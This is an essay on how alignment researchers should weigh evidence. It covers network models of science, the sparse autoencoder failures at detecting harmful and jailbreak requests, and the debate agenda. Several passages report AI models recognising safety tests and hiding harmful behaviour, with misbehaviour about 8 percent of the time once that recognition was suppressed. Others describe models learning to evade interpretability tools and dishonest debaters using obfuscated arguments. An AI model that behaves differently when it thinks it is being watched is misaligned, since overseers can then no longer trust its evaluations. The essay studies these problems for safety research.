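The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities in which researchers always work on whatever they currently think is best. His historical example is research on peptic ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and persuaded most of the field to stop looking. He assumed his stain would reveal any bacteria, but it barely shows the one responsible for most ulcers. For more than twenty years, few people did the work that could have exposed this false auxiliary assumption.

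*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simpler version of Zollman's model, in which clinicians choose between two drugs. Each round works as follows.

1. **Agents.** Each clinician has a degree of belief, random at the start, that the new drug is better than the old one.
2. **Arms.** Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, but the clinicians know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between two slot machines.
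3. **Choice.** Each clinician gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, so only those whose belief in the new drug is above one half produce any evidence about it.
4. **Network.** Each clinician sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. In a complete network everyone sees everything, while in a cycle each person sees only two neighbours' results.
5. **Updating.** Each clinician applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies her odds on the new drug by 0.501/0.499 for every success she sees and divides them by the same number for every failure.

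Suppose a clinician thinks the new drug has a 0.53 probability of being better, and it works for 480 of her 1,000 patients. There were 40 more failures than successes, so her odds fall by about 15 percent and her probability falls to 0.49, and she goes back to the old drug. Even though the new drug is better, roughly one batch of 1,000 patients in ten will have results at least this bad. If such results push every clinician's probability below one half, testing stops and nobody discovers the mistake.

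Zollman found that researchers in complete networks reached agreement faster but settled on the worse drug more often, because one unlucky run could discourage everybody at once. In a cycle, those results reached only a few people, and the rest kept testing.

In a later version, Zollman gave clinicians estimates of both drugs' success rates and varied how firmly they held them. Suppose a clinician starts with an estimate of 50 percent and then sees 480 successes in 1,000 patients. If she holds her estimate as firmly as if she had already seen four patients, she will revise it to 48.0 percent. If she holds it as firmly as if she had seen 4,000, she will revise it only to 49.6 percent. The beliefs Zollman calls extreme are the ones that strongly resist evidence, and they need not be close to 0 or 1.

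With very stubborn clinicians, the complete network became the most reliable, because people no longer abandoned the better drug after a bad run and could eventually learn from everyone's data. The cycle became the least reliable because its members were both stubborn and poorly informed, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Either stubbornness or sparse communication could therefore protect a community from settling too soon, but the combination often kept it from reaching agreement.

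### When the benefit disappears

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simpler model with different numbers and found that sparse communication helps only when the two options are hard to tell apart. With ten clinicians and 1,000 patients each per round, the cycle's advantage in accuracy was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent and above. More people or larger batches of data also reduced the advantage. In a community of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better drug in every run and the complete network in 99.12 percent of runs, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network 20.

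Alignment research looks more like the small, poorly informed communities in which the effect appeared, because it has few decisive tests and some agendas have only a handful of researchers. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these simplified models describe. They also think that when data are already scarce, there are better remedies than withholding data. A community could demand more evidence before it drops a theory, or include people who keep investigating both options after one begins to look worse.

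The second remedy removes much of the need for stubborn beliefs. In Zollman's model, a clinician tests the new drug only if she believes in it, so testing stops when nobody does. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld later studied agents who usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes try the other one. When the agents rarely explored, sparse networks did better, as before. When they explored often, complete networks did better, because the community kept producing evidence about both options that everyone could use.

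### When holdouts stop listening

Holdouts help a community only if its members can still learn from one another. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes the simpler model so that agents trust evidence less when it comes from others whose beliefs are far from their own. The evidence in the model is unbiased, and all agents have the same goals.

The agents update by a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization, which Weatherall (2025) also uses in lectures on the model. In an invented case, a clinician gives the new drug a probability of 0.6. A colleague reports a good result, which the clinician had thought 50 percent likely. If she were certain the report was true, she would move to 0.7, and if she were certain it was false, she would move to 0.5. Her new belief is an average of the two, weighted by how sure she is of the report. If she is 75 percent sure, she moves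 to 0.65. If her colleague's views are so distant from hers that she stays 50 percent sure, her belief in the drug stays at 0.6.

O'Connor and Weatherall find that this can split a community for good and usually leaves it with less accurate beliefs. People who believe in the new drug keep testing it and become more certain as good results accumulate. People who doubt it run no tests of their own, so they can learn only from the believers. But as the believers become more confident, the two groups' beliefs move further apart, and the doubters trust the believers less until they stop responding to the evidence.

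O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors disagree about whether the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects it of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall think discounting the work of people one disagrees with is common and justifiable, since scientists have to judge whose results to rely on, but they do not claim that it is rational for an individual.

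So a community can benefit from a minority that keeps working on its agenda, but can suffer if that minority stops listening to critics. Wu and O'Connor (2022) note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that keep a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. An agenda's supporters are more useful to everyone else if they publish their failures and say what evidence from critics they would accept.

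### Working on an agenda without believing in it

All these arguments concern what people do. In the twenty-researcher example, the community gains because nine people work on the second approach, and it would gain nothing extra if they thought the approach had a 90 percent chance of success. That division assumes a 25 percent chance, and all twenty researchers should hold that estimate. The value of diversity therefore doesn't justify high confidence in an agenda.

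Kitcher doubts that the distinction solves the whole problem. A solitary scientist who wanted to believe only true things would have no reason to develop a theory she thought was probably false. Developing it makes sense if she considers what her colleagues are doing and cares about what the community achieves, or about winning the prize. For the same reasons, an interpretability researcher could attempt complete reverse engineering while thinking that lightweight tools are more likely to succeed.

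It is less clear whether people can keep this up for years. Someone who gives her agenda a one in ten chance of success may leave after the first setback, when the community most needs her to stay. She also has to recruit students and persuade funders, and she may lose both if she is candid about the odds. If some people can persist only by believing their agenda will succeed, a field may still want them, but it should not rely on their estimates of the odds. A funder can pay for their work and have others estimate its chance of success.

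### What a deadline changes

Patience costs more when time is short. Kitcher considers two rival theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the first, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides and settles the dispute, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, and if the dispute remains open it gains nothing. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. With enough people for both theories, dividing is better if:

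p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0.7. If p is 0.8, dividing is worth 0.56 and concentrating is worth 0.2. If a deadline cuts p to 0.2, dividing is worth 0.14, which is less than concentrating. This probably exaggerates the case for concentrating, because Kitcher's formula leaves u₁ unchanged even though a deadline would also reduce what a united community could achieve.

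The twenty-researcher example allows for this if a shorter deadline reduces k for both approaches. Dividing the researchers remains better until k falls to about an eighth of its original value, when even all twenty working on the first approach would have only about a 20 percent chance of success. Time pressure alone therefore has to be severe before a field should put everyone on one agenda. A slow agenda can stop being worth pursuing much sooner, because its chance of succeeding before the deadline may be close to zero.

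A deadline also makes abandoning the right approach more harmful. Ulcer researchers could return to bacteria decades after Palmer's study, but alignment researchers may not have time to rebuild an agenda whose specialists have left. This favours keeping a small team on a doubtful agenda that could still deliver in time. The deadline also supplies the time limit that Feyerabend said Lakatos's account lacked, although nobody knows the exact date. If an agenda's supporters expect dangerous systems in seven years, and think turning a working prototype into something developers can use would take five, they need the prototype within two.

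## Interpretability: how researchers read the failures of sparse autoencoders

The Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler tool on a task where the team had expected them to do better, and it deprioritized SAE research. Other researchers saw the same results and kept working on SAEs. Both groups published their reasons, so the episode is a good test of the arguments about when to stay confident.

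### What the tool is meant to find

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread across many numbers. An SAE is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z₁, z₂, …, zₘ, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from the few that are not:

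x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that the SAE learns, and each z is the strength of one feature. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists features for the Byzantine Empire, the symptoms of meningitis and protests in news headlines.

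Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against the right answer. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the features help with another task.

### A test on harmful requests

In the March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones that users disguise with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

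A standard tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in one layer and flags the request if the sum is high enough. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses only one or a few SAE features. The team predicted that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can fit accidental quirks of its training examples, whereas a probe with only a few meaningful features should have to rely on concepts that matter, such as danger or violence.

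The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some examples were harmful requests with jailbreaks added. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

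The linear probe scored 1.0 on new examples of the familiar kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

### Which assumption to blame

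The team first suspected that its SAEs had learned from the wrong text, because they were trained on general text while the task involved conversations with a chatbot. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap, so the other half needed another explanation. Mayo asks for this kind of check, which showed that the suspected fault was real and how much of the error it explained.

Smith and colleagues considered four:

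- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses.
- The SAEs may have learned the right concepts only in a blurred form.
- Some of the right concepts may be missing from the SAEs altogether.
- The SAEs may represent misleading cues as well as they represent real ones, so a probe with few features has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. If concepts are blurred or missing, better training might fix the problem. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts, the method itself may be at fault. The team also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. If it shouldn't, the failure is weaker evidence against SAEs, but this doubt arose only after the result. The team had planned to treat a success as a sign that SAEs deserved more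 work, and it concluded that the failure was evidence against SAEs as a practical tool, whatever the cause.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a misleading clue in the data. A feature that responded to question marks separated harmful from harmless examples well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before comparing the probes. The linear probe benefited from that cleaning, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

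Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but said the results alone were not enough reason to change course. They wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They changed course because other groups were reporting failures too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had also tested SAE probes in conditions where they should have an advantage, using small datasets, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. According to Peng and colleagues, a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting a concept, and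 that prompting and further training both beat it at making a model write about one. Farrell and colleagues reported poor results when they used SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

A few results favored sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting requests to misuse biology when the probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique did not systematically beat a more flexible kind of ordinary probe.

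### How far four failures should lower confidence

Smith and colleagues thought that the best justification for the field's large investment in SAEs was the hope that they would transform interpretability. Suppose a believer gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that SAEs will do so. She gives 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that a given task is a fair test, meaning that a transformative tool would win it. The rival hypotheses are that SAEs are useless or that they help with only a few jobs. Most of these predict that SAEs will lose to a good simple method even on a fair task, so she sets r, the share of her belief in the rivals that goes to those predicting this loss, at 0.8. These numbers are only illustrative.

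By Dorling's formula, the first failure divides her odds by 1 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 2.2. It also shifts her belief among the rivals towards those that predicted the failure, so r is higher at the next test.

| Independent failures so far | r for the next test | Probability that SAEs will transform the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 22% |

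With these numbers, DeepMind's reaction was reasonable at both stages. A believer would still be fairly confident after one failure but doubtful after four independent ones. To stay near 90 percent confidence, she would have to explain why someone who thought SAEs were overrated should have expected them to beat linear probes.

### Failures with a common cause

The 22 percent figure depends on each test having a separate chance of being unfair, but the tests had a lot in common. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Both studies used Gemma 2 9B, and Wu and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family. In all four studies, the researchers chose a concept first and then tested the SAE on a task involving it. If SAEs for Gemma models are poor, or if SAEs are poorly suited to tasks of this kind, they could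 have failed several of the tests for the same reason.

Papers that share authors can contain the same unnoticed mistake even if everyone is careful and honest, because people who work together tend to build their tools the same way and choose similar comparisons.

Suppose each test still has a 40 percent chance of being unfair, but some of that chance comes from a single fault that would make all four tests unfair. The other numbers stay the same.

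| Chance of one fault that spoils all four tests | Probability that SAEs will transform the field, after four failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 40% | 80% |

In the last row there are no separate faults, so four failures are no stronger evidence than one. Even a one in ten chance of a shared fault makes a large difference, because it gives the believer a much more plausible explanation for the failures than four separate faults, which would have a probability of only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent.

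She should therefore care more about new kinds of test than about more tests of the same kind. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation outside DeepMind, found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception. That rules out some mistakes that only one team might make, but it still tests only the detection of a chosen concept. If SAEs also failed on a different family of models and a different kind of task, that would do more to rule out a fault shared by these tests.

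### High scores from random networks

The believer's starting figure of 90 percent in the calculation needs justification. One common justification was that SAEs scored well on standard measures of quality. Two groups have since found that some of these scores are nearly as high when the SAE has little or nothing to discover.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. A language model then wrote an explanation of each SAE feature, and the researchers measured how well each explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones.

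SAE features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words and stayed simple in later layers, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words from layer to layer. So SAEs seem to pick up something that trained networks have learned, but the usual score does not measure it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so that they could count how many an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, which would normally look like a good result. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK design, which allows a fixed number of active features for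 each input, recovered 43 percent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. The 7 to 9 percent figure therefore applies to three designs in one test, not to SAEs in general.

They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's factual beliefs. The closest matches came from SAEs whose directions had to stay near a random starting point, but each direction could still turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to go from no overlap with a true feature to a similarity of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse on the editing test, scoring about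 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict against SAEs. Better measures may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, for SAEs trained on an image model, some newer scores fall sharply when the SAE is untrained or its activations are random.

If random networks score nearly as well as trained ones, a high score has a Bayes factor close to 1. A believer who had counted such scores as 5 to 1 evidence for SAEs should therefore divide her odds by 5, which lowers her starting point from 90 to 64 percent. If she then saw four failures, with a one in ten chance that they share a common fault, she would end at about 20 percent instead of 55.

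### Discovering concepts instead of using them

In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs fail at one kind of task and succeed at another. In the failed tests, the researcher names a concept and the SAE has to detect it or make a model produce it. In the successful uses, the SAE supplies a long list of concepts and the researcher looks for those that matter. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict reader engagement, and what a model represents internally while it adds numbers or completes a poem.

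They also suggest why SAE probes do worse at detection. An SAE discards some information when it rebuilds the activations, so a probe on the original activations has more information to use. This explains part of DeepMind's result, since linear probes did slightly worse on rebuilt activations than on the originals. It does not fully address the team's prediction that fewer, cleaner features would stop a probe from learning quirks.

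Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the failures were known. By Lakatos's standard, such a change is progressive if it leads to new predictions that come true. Their distinction could meet this standard, because it implies that SAEs should beat simpler methods at discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. The evidence so far is mixed. The question-mark feature in DeepMind's data is one such discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws using simple methods without an SAE. Discovery tasks therefore need the same comparison with simple methods that exposed the failures at detection.

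DeepMind's researchers largely accept the distinction and describe SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery. They lowered the priority of SAEs because they thought this use did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. Someone could agree with Peng and colleagues about what SAEs are good for and with DeepMind about what the next researcher should work on.

### The same failures and a broader claim

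Many people who worked on SAEs had the larger aim of understanding neural networks completely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended this aim in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing at each step instead of guessing from its output. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

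The failures of SAEs count for much less against this broader claim. Here the core is the claim that networks can be fully understood, and the auxiliary is the claim that SAEs find the units in which networks compute. DeepMind's researchers describe a plausible rival to the core, that networks contain some tidy structure and a long tail of messy rules that may never become clear. Even on that view, good features should have helped a probe to detect harmful intent, because the tidy part might be enough for the task. So r is small. If r is 0.05 and the auxiliary starts with a probability of 0.6, the first failure lowers a believer's confidence in the core from 90 to 89 percent. Later failures hardly matter, because the believer has already given up the auxiliary.

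This calculation leaves the core too probable, because it treats the core and the auxiliary as independent. If networks are messy, SAEs are less likely to find clean features in them. Suppose SAEs had a 60 percent chance of finding clean features if full understanding is possible and a 30 percent chance if it is not. Learning for certain that they do not find them would multiply the odds of the core by 0.4/0.7. Someone who started at 90 percent would fall to 84, and someone who started at 30 would fall to 20. Learning that SAEs do find clean features would have doubled the odds.

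Nothing in these figures shows that a high starting point is right. Gao himself writes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

Lee Sharkey, another interpretability researcher, still aims to explain how networks compute but gives up the assumption that SAEs can find the basic units of that computation. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, he applies Kuhn's idea that a field enters a crisis when it accumulates too many problems its usual methods can't solve. He notes that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small SAEs miss some features, and larger ones break features into pieces that are still not basic units. Sharkey thinks DeepMind's report finally turned many people away from SAEs, though he acknowledges that some researchers remain committed to them and still do good work with them.

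His team's alternative, parameter decomposition, divides the network's weights into parts instead of dividing its activations. The parts must add up to the original network, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. In theory, this would prevent the missing and splintered features seen in SAEs. Sharkey says the methods are not yet scalable or robust enough to show this in practice. His proposal meets the demand that anyone who drops an auxiliary hypothesis should replace it, but it has not yet passed tests of its own.

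### A success without sparse autoencoders

A positive result came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is disposed to say at a given point, even if it does not say them. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, which determine the model's next word. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts and over later positions in the text:

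J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates their average effect on the final layer, and the model's output step then converts that estimate into a ranking of words. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's effect in one particular text.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. In safety tests, words such as "fake" sometimes appeared in the lens when the model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing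 those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise kept hidden.

This success supports the claim that looking inside models can help make them safe. So does DeepMind's March 2025 experiment, since the linear probe that beat the SAEs also reads a model's activations. Neither result gives much support to the claim that networks can be fully understood. The representations the lens picks out account for less than 10 percent of the variation in any layer. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the lens as imperfect, partly because its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

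Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model, so those findings are less likely to come from a fault peculiar to Anthropic's models. The groups still overlap, since Subhash Kantamneni, the first author of the 2025 study of SAE probes, also co-wrote the Jacobian lens paper. In a field this small, supporters and critics should both check how many separate teams produced a run of results.

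### Which measure of progress counts

The Google DeepMind team explained its new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team says it made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team thinks it learned far more from tasks with a clear outcome, including the failed prediction about harmful requests.

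The DeepMind team now recommends that researchers pick a goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. One of its examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to behave perfectly in tests, but it had often recognised that they were tests. When researchers weakened that recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would do better.

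Google DeepMind calls the attempt to understand networks completely one bet among several. It does not ask everyone to abandon that attempt, but argues that researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks. In the comments, one critic objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should do open-ended work, but expects that too many people will choose it because they enjoy it.

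Gao prefers to measure understanding directly. One of his tests replaces a feature's activity with the activity its written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another removes everything outside a circuit, the components thought to produce a behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones.

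Gao sees clear progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels. His team can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

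A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the aim makes sense. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If Gao would accept good but incomplete explanations, the commenter could not see how his approach differed from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended the ambitious aim, arguing that simpler tools may stop working if developers train models against them, because the models could learn to hide what the tools detect.

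Gao and the DeepMind team do not seem to disagree much about how SAEs performed, and neither thinks reconstructing activations accurately is enough. They disagree about when work towards full understanding should produce practical benefits. If the benefits arrive only near the end, both a supporter and a sceptic should expect years of poor results on practical tasks. If progress comes in useful steps, as the DeepMind team believes, those results count against the aim of full understanding. Suppose two people are each 90 percent confident that the work is on track, and agree that if it is not, there would certainly be no practical benefits by now. One thinks the chance of seeing no benefits by now was 0.9 even if the work is on track, and ends at 89 percent confidence. The other thinks that chance was 0.3, and ends at 73 percent.

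The DeepMind team's timelines also give it less reason to wait for an approach that helps only once complete. The team puts substantial weight on very capable AI arriving within two to five years and wants its research to be useful within about ten.

Both sides could accept some tests. The DeepMind team counts any falsifiable prediction that follows from a claimed explanation as a valid task. It also praises an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and another group, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Before anyone builds one, the two sides could agree on what someone who understood the model should be able to predict about its behaviour. Gao and his critics both expect the strongest tests to give scores of zero for now, so another year of zeros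 would not change anyone's mind. Gao could also say by what date he expects a score above zero.

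## Debate: a negative result found by the agenda's own proponents

Researchers argued about sparse autoencoders partly because they had not agreed beforehand on what a fair test would be. Debate, by contrast, has had an explicit core claim since 2018. Its most serious setback came from people trying to make it work. They published the problem in 2020 and said they had no solution, so supporters could not easily dismiss it as hostile criticism.

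### Why honest debaters should win

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Their core claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and systems that play often enough should learn it.

In one of their examples, Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check.

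Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect play, a judge with little time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. But the proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which half is wrong.

Their only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits that the judge could not see. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. A judge shown six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent of the time otherwise. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the experiment was a better test of whether debate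 can bring out hidden evidence than of whether it can expose bad reasoning.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, debaters who used ambiguous words were cross-examined about what they had meant. Some judges recruited online were inattentive, so the team screened judges for attention and critical reasoning. The team had therefore dealt with several auxiliary assumptions that might have explained the failure before it reached the problem it could not fix.

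That problem is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and offers two steps:

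1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater can show by a standard test that the number is not prime, so at least one step must be false. But she can't tell which one without information about the factors that nobody has. Barnes and Christiano use the example to show the structure of the problem. They do not think this case would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring.

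They also give a method in formal logic for splitting a false claim into two steps, exactly one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Splitting every step again gives four steps, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and each is 99.9 percent likely to be true. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding the false one.

The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and can also fail if one step is wrong. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is probably sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust little beyond what the debaters could have written out and checked in full.

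Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years before. The new finding was that people could build such arguments in ordinary language and, as far as the team could tell, could do so for every physics question it had studied. But when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Two repairs and their assumptions

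The first repair gives up the step-by-step narrowing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps to win, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially more. They also assume that the debaters can write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large piece of software, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning was short.

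The second repair, prover-estimator debate, keeps the narrowing but changes who chooses what to dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a game that works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
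4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one the judge can check.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the RSA-2048 case, he could give each of the two steps a probability of one half. Alice cannot show that either probability is wrong, because neither of them knows the factors. Two steps that are each as likely to be false as true do not support her conclusion.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by slightly doubting every step. The theorem therefore assumes that the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as probable when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps all to be true. If Bob lowers each from certainty to 99.9 percent, the chance that all of them hold falls to 37 percent, so the argument is unstable. If the conclusion needs only 600 of the 1,000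 to be true, the same doubts barely change its probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only for true arguments to win. False arguments should lose on average even without it.

The first version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and corrected the definition. Anyone who became more confident in debate because of the 2025 proof was relying on a theorem that did not hold as stated, although the corrected version reaches a similar conclusion.

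*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work with another set of rules, which has guarantees for the worst case and for a stronger standard in which honest play is best whatever the opponent does.

### Whether the repairs predicted anything new

Lakatos would ask whether each repair led to a new prediction that then came true. Doubly-efficient debate does poorly at producing a new prediction. It proves something new about opponents with far greater computing power, but it avoids obfuscation by restricting debate to arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano had already identified such arguments as the ones that could be trusted.

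Prover-estimator debate does better because it leads to new predictions that researchers can test. If the theory applies to real systems, training should push the prover towards stable arguments, and the estimator should beat false arguments even when it cannot find the mistake.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made what they describe as the first attempt. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the two roles, prover and estimator, on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent throughout training with the smallest model, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

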